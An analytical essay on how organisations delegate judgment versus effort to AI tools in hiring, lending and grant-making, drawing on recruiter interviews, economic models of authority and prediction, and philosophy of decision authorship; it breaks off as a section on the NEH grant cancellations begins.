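# Delegating judgment and delegating effort: whether organisations still make their own decisions when AI shapes the reasoning

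## What an organisation hands over when AI helps it decide

Organisations use AI systems to help them decide whom to hire, whom to lend to, which insurance claims to pay and which projects to fund. Typically the system scores, ranks or summarises the cases, and a member of staff then approves the result. About one firm in five (20.2%) used AI in 2025, compared with 8.7% two years earlier, according to OECD figures cited in Tony Bader's *The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026). Some of the help these systems give only saves work, but some of it settles questions that the organisation used to settle for itself, and the people who approve the results cannot always tell which.

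Effort is work toward an answer, such as searching, calculating or drafting, when someone else has already fixed the question and the standard of success. Judgment is deciding what the question is, what counts as evidence, how to weigh outcomes, or whether a rule fits the case at hand. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from the management research centre MIT CISR, gives an example of delegated effort. At the telecoms company One NZ, marketers describe the customers they want to reach, and an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks largely by itself) turns the description into a database query. The marketers already know whom the campaign is for, and the agent saves them from writing the query. If the agent also chose the audience, it would take over some of the judgment.

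### The parts of a hiring decision

Most cases are less clear-cut than that one. Suppose a recruiter has to hire a payroll manager, and 300 people apply. This single decision has at least seven parts. She frames the question, finds candidates, gathers evidence about them, predicts how each would do, weighs the predictions against one another, chooses, and gives her reasons.

AI tools now play a part in all seven, though not equally. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 recruiters in the United States in late 2025 about their use of generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text on request. The researchers sought out people who already used it, so the interviews are evidence of how recruiters use it, not of how common that use is.

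Framing a decision is almost entirely a matter of judgment. In hiring, someone has to decide whether a payroll manager needs a degree or whether eight years of running a payroll would do, and whether a career gap is a warning. LinkedIn sells an AI agent called Hiring Assistant that proposes answers. It turns a job description and the hiring manager's notes into a list of qualifications, according to SHRM's *LinkedIn Debuts AI Agent to Streamline Recruiting Tasks*. Brandon Hall Group's *LinkedIn's Talent Solution* adds that the list separates required qualifications from preferred ones and that recruiters can refine it. Recruiters are still doing the framing only if they question the list rather than click past it. A recruitment director told Surati and colleagues that his team runs its conversation with the hiring manager through Google's Gemini and gets back themes, interview questions and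 scoring rubrics, after which "we don't have to do too much beyond that". The conversation included the firm's own judgment, but if nobody edits the rubric, it is hard to know how much of that judgment it reflects.

Finding candidates is closer to effort than to judgment. Software searched candidate databases long before ChatGPT, and few people would call that a loss of control. But a search still involves small judgments, because the wording of the criteria has to be matched to the wording of people's profiles. Somebody, or some program, has to decide whether "compensation operations" counts as payroll. A very precise specification can also leave too small a pool, as a LinkedIn representative warns in Recruiting News Network's *LinkedIn's First Agent, Hiring Assistant, Expands Availability Globally After First Year*.

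Gathering evidence can involve both effort and judgment. Transcribing an interview takes effort but not judgment, while summarising it requires a view about which remarks mattered, and that view can come from the recruiter or the AI. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed tells the tool what to extract, such as a candidate's experience with large business clients, so she decides what to look for and the tool finds it. Another asks for a summary of all the answers and attaches it to the file for the hiring manager. The full transcript is there too, but he said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to go back to it, so in practice the summary replaces the interview.

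Recruitment tools often express their predictions as suitability or "fit" scores, according to *Meaningful human involvement*, a publication of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Calculating such a score is effort, but deciding what it should predict is judgment. A payroll manager who stays ten years and one who modernises the department in two could both count as successes, and the same applicant may score well on one measure and badly on the other. The score may also fail to track qualifications at all. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) sets out a way to check this for screeners built on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The audit alters the qualifications on a set of baseline résumés to produce 210 variants, then tests against 14 job descriptions whether a screener's verdicts change when the qualifications do. A tool could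 pass this audit and still predict the wrong outcome for a particular employer.

An organisation can most easily lose judgment without noticing when it lets AI weigh the criteria. When the recruiter weighs candidates herself, she can usually say that reliability matters more to her than charm. A language model that ranks the same candidates also favours some qualities over others, but nobody wrote down how much each one counts, so researchers have to infer it. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) does this with a method that labour economists developed for studying human recruiters. It puts the model in the recruiter's role, varies the profiles, and tests which features the model emphasises, downplays or overlooks. An employer can therefore find out what standard its ranking applies, but only by running an experiment after someone else's training process has set that standard.

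AI screening can determine the outcome for most job applicants, even when a person makes the final offer. Surati and colleagues examined the hiring software that came up in their interviews and found AI functions at every stage from designing the job to interviewing, but none for making the final offer. That offer only determines which of a few finalists gets the job. By then, screening has rejected perhaps 290 of the 300 applicants. One interviewee said she didn't need to double-check whom her filter removed. Another said she could "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of applicants that her screening agent had approved.

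The last thing an organisation may hand over is the reasons for its decision. According to Brandon Hall Group, Hiring Assistant supplies an explanation for each candidate it shortlists. A recruiter who already has her reasons and uses the tool to phrase them is delegating only effort, as she would by dictating a letter. But if she has none until the tool offers some, she is adopting the tool's reasons as her own, and she may be unable to tell whether they match what determined the ranking.

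### AI mediation and its forms

AI mediation is the general term for arrangements in which evidence reaches the person who decides through an AI system. These arrangements differ in how much they leave for that person to decide.

| Form | What the recruiter receives | What is no longer open when she starts |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A number for each applicant | What makes an applicant good, and how much each quality counts |
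| Ranking | All 300 applicants in order | The same, and also whom she reads first |
| Summary | Half a page on an hour's interview | Which remarks were worth keeping |
| Draft | A job advertisement, a rubric or a rejection letter | The wording, and often the criteria, unless she rewrites them |
| Recommendation | Eight names to interview | The answer, unless she objects |
| Delegated task | A finished stage, such as a screened pool | Everything inside that stage, including the people she never sees |

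Even the mildest use of AI can bring the model's preferences into a decision. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in workplace uses of language models, counts asking a chatbot whether a hiring consideration is sound as one such use, and points out that any leaning the model has on the question becomes an input to the human decision. A recruiter who has AI draw up a shortlist delegates both effort and judgment, because the AI saves her from reading 300 applications by applying a standard to all of them. She can't avoid the reading without relying on some standard, but she can choose it, or at least inspect it.

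### Formal and real authority

The recruiter still has the right to pick anyone she likes. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls this right to decide formal authority. The paper, which is about people rather than machines, distinguishes it from real authority, which is effective control over what gets decided. Someone with formal authority can lack real authority when they know much less than the person making the proposal. In one of the paper's examples, a board of directors has formal authority over executives but may still end up dominated by them.

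The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who proposes a project. The principal's expected payoff is

*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*

Here *B* is the value to her of her favourite project, *E* is the probability that she learns enough to pick it herself, and *e* is the probability that the agent learns enough to propose something. *α* (alpha) measures how well their aims agree, as the fraction of *B* she can expect when the agent's favourite goes ahead instead of hers. *g(E)* is the effort it takes her to become informed, which rises more and more steeply as *E* increases.

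In a hiring example with invented numbers, the recruiter is the principal and the ranking is the agent. She has time to know the pool properly in one case out of ten (*E* = 0.1), the ranking is useful in nine out of ten (*e* = 0.9), and the candidate it places first is worth 80% as much to her as the one she would choose (*α* = 0.8). Her own view then settles 10% of the hires and the ranking settles 81%, though she signs off on all of them. This isn't laziness, because approving the ranking's proposals when she doesn't know the pool brings her total to about 75% of the best possible value, before subtracting the effort of her reading, compared with 10% if she acted only on what she knew herself.

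The formula also implies that she gains less from her own knowledge as the tool improves. The gain from one more unit is *B(1 − eα)*, which is 0.28*B* in the example and falls to about 0.15*B* if *α* rises to 0.95. She then has less reason to look at the applications, so real authority drifts toward the tool even when everyone behaves sensibly. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that have the same effect, and recruiters face plenty of both. LinkedIn, which sells Hiring Assistant, says early users of the product review 62% fewer profiles, as Recruiting News Network reports.

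The analogy is imperfect. The agent in the model is a person with career interests, whereas a ranking has no interests of its own, though its vendor may. This difference matters less than it seems, because *α* can stand for any mismatch between the ranking's criteria and the employer's needs. A bigger problem is that the principal in the model knows *α*. A recruiter using a bought-in tool generally doesn't, so she can't tell whether it makes sense to defer to the ranking.

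Employers can misread their own position too. Most of those that spoke to the ICO regarded their tools as decision support, but the regulator judged from the evidence that in practice they were making solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's summary of this work, draws on more than 30 employers who volunteered between March 2025 and January 2026. The work was not an audit, and it can't be used to estimate how common this is among British employers in general. Volunteers are, if anything, likely to be more careful than other employers.

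### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It differs from deferring to a better-informed adviser, which can be reasonable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted work, and says that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result.

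Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which Skitka's *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, defines separately. An error of commission happens when someone acts on wrong automated advice without checking it or despite contrary signs. For example, a recruiter filling a job that needs payroll experience invites an applicant with a fit score of 92, although the résumé open on her screen shows no payroll work. An error of omission happens when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Two applicants submit the same work history word for word, and the recruiter doesn't notice because her tool isn't built to compare histories. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, finds that imperfect decision aids lead to both kinds of error. It also finds that complacency, the related habit of monitoring a system too little when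 other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Experiments differ a good deal on how often people follow bad advice from current AI systems.

### What it takes to author a decision

An organisation authors a decision when three testable conditions hold: people authorised to make the decision set its criteria, can give the reasons that produced it, and would have decided otherwise if they had found those reasons bad. This is a stricter standard than having the right to decide or signing the decision, neither of which shows that the organisation did the deciding. As Bader writes, a signature "tells us who was accountable" but not who shaped the decision.

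The test of criteria is about who set the standard. The recruiter passes if she or the hiring manager decided that eight years of running a payroll could replace a degree. It doesn't matter who typed the list, and she can still pass if she adopts a tool's suggestion after thinking about it. If the tool proposed "degree required" and she kept it because the box was already ticked, nobody at the firm set that criterion.

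The test of reasons is harder to pass when a score decides which applications a hiring manager reads. Suppose she tells an unsuccessful applicant that others had more relevant experience. That may well be true, but it isn't why he was rejected, because she never read his application. His score put him below the cutoff, possibly because he had an unusual job title.

The test of responsiveness is whether anyone at the firm would have noticed and acted if, say, the tool had been scoring people lower for having worked abroad. A recruiter who reads twenty randomly chosen low-ranked applications each time has some chance of noticing, while a colleague with the same right to overrule the tool but no time to read has practically none. AI mediation doesn't always reduce responsiveness. A chief executive told Surati and colleagues that she had been set against one applicant because someone on her team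 already knew the woman. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant anyway, and the chief executive dropped her objection, which was a poor one, and hired the woman after finding her take-home assessments very good.

Organisations arguably never met this standard, even before AI. A junior colleague drew up the shortlist, and plenty of hiring ran on instinct that nobody could have explained. One of the recruiters in the same interviews says her own bias is "so imbued in all of our hiring". The comparison should therefore be with real offices, not an ideal one. But the junior colleague belongs to the organisation, takes instructions from it, and can explain why number 41 was rejected. If the firm buys in a ranking, it may have nobody who can explain the rejection.

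Authorship is also separate from legal responsibility. An interviewee who let an agent screen her applicants told Surati and colleagues that she felt in control because "I am still the responsible one". She may be right that she is responsible, but it doesn't follow that she made the decisions. The law can hold an employer responsible for a rejection even if nobody at the firm ever knew the reason for it, and British rules on solely automated decisions apply to the employers in the regulator's report whether or not they thought they were making such decisions. Naming a responsible person is still useful. One NZ requires every AI agent it deploys to have a named business owner, and MIT CISR describes those owners as monitoring performance and testing accuracy. That work makes it more likely that someone will notice a bad reason, which naming an owner would not do by itself.

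Authorship doesn't guarantee a good decision either. The recruiter could insist on ten years' experience, read every application, explain her reasons honestly, be willing to change her mind, and still hire someone hopeless, in which case the firm would have authored a bad decision. Decisions can also be good without being authored, as Skitka's first experiment illustrates on a small scale. Students carried out simulated flight tasks, some with an automated monitoring aid and some without. Those with the aid got more right overall, but when it failed to announce an event, they missed the event far more often than the other students did, even though their own gauges, which they knew to be accurate, showed every one.

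## Whether judgment can be separated from computation, and what makes a decision one's own

Dividing a decision into judgment and effort assumes that the two can be separated. People have argued about this for at least fifty years, usually by asking what computers can do. Some hold that computers can calculate but never judge, while others see human judgment as another kind of calculation. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a decision belong to the person or organisation that announces it.

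### Judgment and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was alarmed that people thought it was intelligent. According to Just Tech's summary of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is computation, which can ultimately be programmed, while choosing depends on judgment, which can take account of emotions and other non-mathematical factors. In these terms, a bank's scoring system decides that an applicant falls below the cutoff, but people at the bank chose where to set it.

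*Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes passages from two separate arguments by Weizenbaum. The first concerns the meaning of "judgment". Weizenbaum thought the word shouldn't be applied to a computer's output, because that output follows from logic alone and could only have come out one way. The second argument is moral. He accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may get some of them right, but he held that they "ought not be given such tasks" because they would reach their answers on a basis no human being should accept.

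The argument about the word is less convincing now. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce several answers, but nobody thinks this randomness gives them judgment. Judgment therefore can't depend on whether the outcome was fixed in advance. The moral argument holds up better, though Weizenbaum was slightly inconsistent about how long it would apply. He wrote that computers would "always and necessarily" decide on unacceptable bases, but his reason was that nobody had a way of making computers wise at the time.

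In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith similarly distinguished reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the "calculative rationality" of present-day computers, a phrase quoted in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms* by Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum. Smith put special quotation marks around words like "recognition" and "decision-making" when he applied them to computers, to show that the meaning comes from the people interpreting the output.

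Management scholars Moser and colleagues apply Smith's distinction between judgment and reckoning to organisations. Judgment, in their sense, takes account of a decision's social and historical setting and requires imagination and empathy. Reckoning treats data as correct facts and can include only values that somebody fixed beforehand. They draw on the American philosopher John Dewey's idea that people form their standard while judging a case. Dewey thought that applying a finished standard to a case did not count as judgment.

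Suppose a loan officer meets an applicant whose income collapsed for a year while she nursed her mother. The bank's rule treats a fall in income as a warning. Thinking about her case, the officer realises that the rule is meant to catch people who can't hold down a job, and that she isn't one of them. He now has a better standard than before. A scoring system could include a variable for time spent caring for relatives, but only if somebody had already thought of it.

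Moser and colleagues argue from this that organisations can't make AI responsible by building their values into it. Organisations would have to turn those values into fixed rules, which would leave them with more reckoning and a false sense of control. Moser and colleagues also think the habit spreads to people. Someone who wears a fitness tracker may come to think of health as whatever the tracker measures, and a bank could start to think of a good customer as one with a high score.

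This argument was stronger in 2021, when they published it, than it is now. They had in mind systems that learn to label pictures or win games, working toward a goal people set in advance. A current language model, given the applicant's letter, could well point out that the rule isn't meant for a year spent nursing a parent, even though no programmer had anticipated her case. One could reply that the model is only reproducing patterns in text, but that shifts the argument from what the system can produce to what goes on inside it, which the bank can't see in its loan officer either.

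Dewey's definition is also demanding. Under it, an officer who spends the day faithfully applying bank policy would not be judging at all, and a lot of office work is like this.

### Simon's view of human judgment

Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics and helped to found AI research, would have rejected the idea that judgment and computation are different in kind. His theory of bounded rationality holds that people have limited time, information and attention, and so settle for an option that is good enough. Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, stresses that he meant the theory to cover machines as well. For Simon, human and artificial thinking were both computation under constraint. On this view, the loan officer and the scoring system are doing the same sort of thing with different inputs and limits.

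Przegalinska was replying to Jemielniak's *The Optimization Trap* (2026), which draws on Simon for nearly the opposite purpose. In her account, Jemielniak reads Simon as showing that rules of thumb often suit the settings people use them in, and that good organisational judgment takes more than optimisation. Jemielniak concludes that AI is good at narrow computational tasks but a poor substitute for organisational judgment. Przegalinska objects that he compares AI with an idealised picture of people. She cites 1978 research by Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who found that organisations tend to respond to errors by adjusting what they do without questioning the norms behind it. A bank can do this without AI if it raises its cutoff whenever defaults rise and never asks whether it is lending to the right people.

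She is right about the comparison, but Simon's theory leaves out who supplies the alternatives and the aims. It treats a decision as a rational choice among alternatives, reached by processing information. *Making Choices Rational*, a critical essay on his influence, objects that he never questioned the premise of rationality. Even if supplying the alternatives and aims is also computation, it matters whose computation it was. A credit committee and a software vendor could both arrive at a cutoff of 90% by the same reasoning, but the bank would have done that reasoning only if it came from the committee.

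### Prediction and payoffs

Economists have a way of drawing the line that doesn't depend on any theory of the mind. In the model of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, a decision-maker picks an action *x* from a set *X*. How well it turns out depends on a state of the world *θ* (theta), which she doesn't know. The function *u(x, θ)* gives the payoff of each action in each state. A prediction provides a signal *s*, which changes her probabilities for the states to *F(θ|s)*. She then solves

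*max over x in X of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ|s)*

That is, she averages each action's payoff across the states, weighted by how likely each state now is, and chooses the action with the highest average. Prediction provides *F*, and judgment provides *u*. In textbook decision theory, people are assumed to know *u* already, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that people have to work it out state by state, which takes time and effort.

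A premise is a statement of fact or value from which someone reasons to a decision. The probabilities are premises of fact, and the payoffs are at least partly premises of value.

Take a lender who earns 10 if a borrower repays and loses 90 if the borrower defaults. Refusing the loan yields 0. If *p* is the probability of repayment, approving is worth

*10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90*

which is above zero only when *p* is above 0.9. An applicant with a repayment probability of 0.85 would cost the lender 5 on average, so the lender refuses. Now suppose a default costs only 40. Approving is worth *50p − 40*, the threshold falls to 0.8, and the same applicant is worth 2.5. She goes from refusal to approval although the prediction about her hasn't changed at all. Whoever set the threshold made the judgment, whether that was the lender's board or the supplier of the score, and the EU's highest court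 has had to rule on a credit score that played this sort of role.

If a repaid loan gains the lender *G*, a default loses it *L*, and refusal is still worth nothing, the threshold is *L/(G + L)*. A lender who uses a threshold of *t* is therefore acting as if a default were *t/(1 − t)* times as bad as a repayment is good, which is nine times at 0.9 and nineteen times at 0.95. The people running the lender may never have discussed this ratio or realised that their threshold implies one.

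Giving refusal a value of zero is also a judgment. A credit union that exists to serve its members might count turning one away as a loss of 10. If it still counts a default as a loss of 90, it should approve anyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.8, because approving someone just below the old threshold is now better than refusing them.

Prediction and judgment can each be useless without the other. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of two kinds of customer, those who always pay late and those who repay early and so pay less interest. She hasn't worked out what either kind is worth, and thinks each is as likely to earn her 10 as to lose her 20. She therefore expects to lose 5 on average and turns them all away. A perfect forecast of which kind each customer is wouldn't change her decision, because she expects to lose 5 on both.

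Now suppose she does the work and finds she earns 10 on each late payer and loses 20 on each early repayer. If she can't tell them apart, she still expects to lose 5 per applicant, so she turns them all away. With both the forecast and the payoffs, she lends to the late payers and makes an average of 5 per applicant. More generally, Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgment are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, as long as judgment isn't too difficult. In complex settings, much depends on whether better prediction leads to full automation.

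Agrawal and colleagues' model is about knowing what one wants, while Aghion and Tirole's, applied to the recruiter, was about knowing the candidates, so their implications only appear to conflict. The recruiter gained less from her own knowledge as the ranking improved because the ranking could replace it. An organisation that buys an excellent predictor has less reason to read individual applications and more reason to argue about its threshold, but it could easily stop doing both.

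The person who receives the prediction may not be the right person to make the judgment. Agrawal and colleagues discuss a program that gives a liver mass a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant. Somebody has to judge how bad it would be to biopsy a harmless mass or to leave a malignant one alone. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether that should be the radiologist or someone later in the process.

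### Judgments inside the prediction

This model's weakness is that it makes predictions look free of judgment. Somebody has to decide what a credit score predicts. An applicant might have an 85% chance of never missing a payment and a 95% chance of repaying in full. Suppose the supplier of the score counts one late payment as a default and so gives her 0.85, while the lender based its approval threshold of 0.9 on the cost of writing off a whole loan. The lender will refuse her, although by its own standard it should approve. Both probabilities are correct and the payoffs haven't changed, so the mistake comes from the supplier's definition of default, which perhaps nobody at the lender has read.

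Choosing the data also takes judgment. A lender only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them, so its records contain the least information about the kinds of people it used to turn away. Someone has to decide whether those records are good enough to use.

Przegalinska discusses an American healthcare algorithm that allocated care using the cost of a patient's treatment as a proxy for need. Use of healthcare differed by race, so cost was a systematically misleading guide to need. She treats this as a reason to choose better proxies and audit them, not to give up on algorithms. That seems right, but more accurate prediction wouldn't have helped, because an algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would have misjudged need just as systematically.

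Agrawal and colleagues could answer that all this belongs in *u*. If the states were detailed enough to separate late payment from total loss, and treatment cost from illness, the payoffs could account for these differences. That is true in principle, but nobody describes the world in that much detail, and the person who chooses which details to drop has already done some of the judging. Zeiser (2024) makes a related point about responsibility in *Owning Decisions*, arguing that decision-support tools make it hard to say whose value judgments a decision reflects. The problem is most obvious when an AI recommends an action, but Zeiser thinks it can also arise when the AI only describes the facts.

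The model is also wrong in the other direction, because its category of judgment includes some predictions. If the lender takes a car as security, its loss on a default depends mostly on the car's resale price, which software can estimate. But accounting can't settle how much the lender should care about turning away a member, or about what a default does to the family that borrowed.

In 2019 Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only humans could supply the payoffs. They wrote that, apart from some experiments in closed environments, an AI had no way to work out a utility function held by humans. Language models have made that assumption doubtful. A lender can now ask ChatGPT how heavily to weigh a default and get a number with a paragraph of reasons, much as the recruitment director in the American interviews gets scoring rubrics from Gemini.

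It isn't obvious what such a number represents, because the lender sees the same number in the same confident prose in each of three cases. It may be an estimate of what defaults typically cost, which is a prediction. If the model was given the credit committee's minutes, it may be a forecast of what the committee would say, which is also a prediction, though of somebody else's judgment. Or the committee may have no view, in which case the model's number settles the question without forecasting anybody's judgment.

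### What the line is for

Basing the distinction on what machines can't do is risky. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that they needed human judgment as an assumption. Moser and colleagues argued that machines are incapable of it, but much of their argument depended on the systems of the day. Someone who defends human judgment only on these grounds will have to concede more whenever the systems improve.

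The distinction between judgment and computation holds up better if it is about what an organisation should not delegate without realising it. It then matters little whether Simon was right about the mind. This reading also explains why the same operation can be effort in one bank and judgment in another. If a board has decided to maximise expected profit and has settled on payoffs of 10 and 90, calculating the threshold of 0.9 is arithmetic that software may as well do. If the board has decided neither and the software comes with 0.9 as the default, a bank that uses it has delegated a judgment about who gets a loan.

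Awareness isn't always enough, though. Weizenbaum would have objected to a court handing its sentencing to a computer even if it did so knowingly and after a full debate, because he objected to the handover itself. For some decisions about people's lives, he may be right. But most of what firms and public bodies do with AI is less dramatic than sentencing, and there the more common danger is that they don't notice they have handed anything over.

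### Control without authorship

Philosophers have mostly approached ownership through the idea of meaningful human control, which began in the debate over autonomous weapons. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) sets out and then criticises the two conditions that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave for such control in 2018. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to have a proper moral understanding of what it does.

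For a lender, tracking would mean that if the board concluded it had been too hard on first-time borrowers, approvals would change to match. Tracing would mean that someone at the lender or its supplier understands what the score does and how a refusal affects applicants. Together, these conditions rule out a clerk approving whatever appears on the screen without understanding it.

Walton argues that a person can meet both conditions and still have authored nothing. In his example, a firm trains a system on its hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer". The system returns a ranked shortlist, which the recruiter is free to override, and the firm can name the person who signed off each hire. But nobody decided that "high performer", as the system defines it, was the right thing to look for in this job. The recruiter took the definition from the system, which had derived it from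 the firm's hiring records.

Walton calls this an answerability gap. Earlier writers worried that when machines act autonomously, nobody might be connected closely enough to the outcome to be responsible for it. In his example, plenty of people are connected to the outcome, but nobody exercised judgment about the aims and standards behind the ranking. He still expects the recruiter to be blamed, because she is junior and the firm can easily dismiss her and give the same ranking to her successor.

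Walton considers a good reply that a defender of meaningful human control could make. Tracking requires the system to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, so a system with a biased or foolish standard for high performers isn't tracking those reasons and already fails the theory's test. Walton accepts this reading but says it misses his point. The two conditions compare a system's behaviour with reasons that come from somewhere else, and they don't specify who had the job of deciding which reasons were relevant. He argues that a system's standard can be right even if nobody decided on it, and gives the example of helpdesk software that sorts tickets by how likely they are to escalate, using a definition of escalation that everyone accepts. The operator understands the software well, but may never have decided how good a prediction has to be before she acts on it.

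The lender is a better example than the helpdesk, where it is hard to see what anyone loses. Suppose two credit committees both use a threshold of 0.9. One considered 0.8 but kept 0.9 because it worked out that a default costs 90. The other never changed the setting that came with the software. For now they treat every applicant identically, and they have the same power to change the rule. Then both lenders start taking cars as security, and the cost of a default drops to 40. The first committee has a reason to reconsider its threshold, because it knows the 90 was the basis for it. The second doesn't know that its threshold depended on anything, so it will probably keep refusing people at 0.85 whom it would have been glad to lend to.

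Walton names five points at which someone must exercise judgment: the ends a system serves, the standards for its output, the checking of that output, its acceptance, and the final form that somebody stands behind. People can settle the ends and standards once, in advance, but the other three come up with every decision. His example of success is a doctor who has AI draft her clinical notes. The medical profession set the standards, she took them on when she joined it, and she checks each draft against what happened in the appointment before signing. Walton calls this adoption, and contrasts it with the hiring firm, which "bought a tool that happened to contain a definition of merit".

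Others require less of the decision-maker. Schmidt argues in *That wasn't me!* that recruiters who follow an automated recommendation can understand the moral significance of what they are doing, and be accountable for it, if they have the right kind of explanation. Zeiser's remedy, as Walton reports it, is to put the decision-maker in a position to endorse the values the system presupposes. Walton replies that being ready to defend a standard you were given is different from having set it.

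Walton is right that these are different, but his standard is much harder to check. A minute saying that the committee "considered and approved" the supplier's threshold reads the same whether the members argued for an hour or approved it without discussion. A record of the alternative they rejected, and why, would be better evidence. Walton is an independent researcher whose company builds AI systems for small businesses, and his preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, is itself a test case. It discloses that several AI models helped with the drafting, and that he originated the thesis, set the standards and checked every citation. By his account that makes him its author, but readers have only his word that he did these things.

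### Organisations as agents

A bank has no mind, so it isn't obvious how it could make a decision of its own. In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who holds which position and rules for recognising when those people's acts count as the corporation's own. When a bank's credit committee votes according to the rules, the result is the bank's decision, whatever private motives the members had.

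French wanted to show how corporations could be morally responsible, and his account may be enough for that. But it is too permissive as a test of whether a decision is an organisation's own. Under his account, a threshold that came with the software becomes the bank's decision as soon as the purchasing committee signs the contract in the proper form, just as it would if the board had debated it at length.

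In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit look more closely at how a group reasons, starting with a puzzle about voting. Suppose a bank's policy is to approve a loan if the applicant can afford it and the bank permits its purpose, and three committee members vote on an application.

| Member | Can she afford it? | Is the purpose permitted? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
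| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the committee goes by the last column, it refuses the loan and can't give a reason that most of its members believe. If it goes by the first two columns, it approves a loan that two of its three members would have refused, but it can give consistent reasons for its decision. For List and Pettit, a group that reasons in the second way can have views of its own, which aren't simply the views of most of its members.

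The source of the premises therefore matters. Suppose all three members read an AI summary of the application that says the purpose is permitted, and they accept this without checking. The second member now votes to approve, and the majority says yes in every column. The committee looks more coherent, but its members had disagreed about what the bank's policy allows, and now nobody will raise the issue. They still vote and can still give reasons for the result, but the AI settled the one question that required their judgment.

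List and Pettit also think that a group is fit to be held responsible only if it can judge how good or bad its options are and get the evidence it needs to do so. A firm that can't find out which qualities raise an applicant's ranking falls short of this condition in its hiring, even if it meets it elsewhere.

### Staff, consultants and software

One objection is that firms have always delegated judgment. We still say that a bank makes its own lending decisions when branch managers make them, and that a company has a strategy when consultants wrote it. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis (2026) says that much of the alarm about delegating to AI agents resembles a moral panic. He thinks the same things matter as when delegating to people: the task, the controls and who remains accountable.

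Spinellis's two examples of failure involve no AI. At Barings Bank, the trader Nick Leeson effectively controlled both his trading and the back office that was supposed to track it, and nobody was clearly responsible for supervising him. The losses he hid brought the bank down in 1995. Boeing relied on a worldwide network of suppliers to deliver large finished sections of its 787 airliner, and the programme was nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget. Spinellis concludes that an organisation that outsources work should keep enough expertise to specify the work, assess it and replace the supplier.

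The objection shows that delegating judgment is normal and often wise, but not that the organisation remains the author whenever it delegates. By the standard of criteria, reasons and responsiveness, Barings' management didn't author Leeson's trades either. The inquiry found that managers had failed to understand the activity they had delegated or to act on warnings. A company that adopts a consultant's strategy without being able to say why it is good is much like a firm with a bought-in ranking. Walton similarly concedes that people failed his standard long before AI, but says that failing is now easier and less noticeable. That is plausible, but he has no measurements to support it.

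Software differs from staff in some ways that matter here. A branch manager has usually spent years learning what the bank wants, and she may object when an instruction makes no sense. Spinellis doubts that an AI agent would often hesitate or object, and he points out that an agent can repeat one small misunderstanding thousands of times. If the manager explains in March why she refused an applicant, her boss can hold her to the same principle in June. A lender may be unable to do this with a model, because the supplier can change how the model behaves without telling the lender or changing its name.

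The comparison doesn't always favour people. Managers and language models can both give good reasons afterwards that had little to do with the decision. A lender can rerun an application through its software with one detail changed to see whether that detail made the difference, which it can't do with a manager who remembers the first version. Przegalinska cites the argument that formal systems can be easier to challenge than human discretion for this sort of reason. A lender that runs such checks may know more about why its software refuses people than it ever knew about why its managers did, but it needs someone who can tell a bad reason from a good one.

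Perhaps the biggest difference is how the delegation begins. A lender that lets a branch manager use her discretion on anyone between 0.8 and 0.9 has had to think about which cases to give her and why she can be trusted with them. It knows it gave her this discretion, so it can take it back. But a lender that installs a scoring product may believe it has only bought a faster way of doing what it did before.

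## Humanities grants cancelled with the help of ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholarship, archives, museums and documentaries. In early April 2025, letters in the name of its acting chairman, Michael McDonald, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly societies, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued. On 7 May 2026, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful and barred the government from enforcing them. Her opinion draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, and gives an unusually full account of how a chatbot's answers became official decisions.

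### How NEH normally decided

Congress gave NEH's chairperson the power to award grants. With narrow exceptions, the chairperson must wait for a recommendation from a council made up mostly of private citizens with a record in the humanities. Expert panels and NEH staff assess each application before it reaches the council. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that chairpersons had followed the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trusted the peer review.

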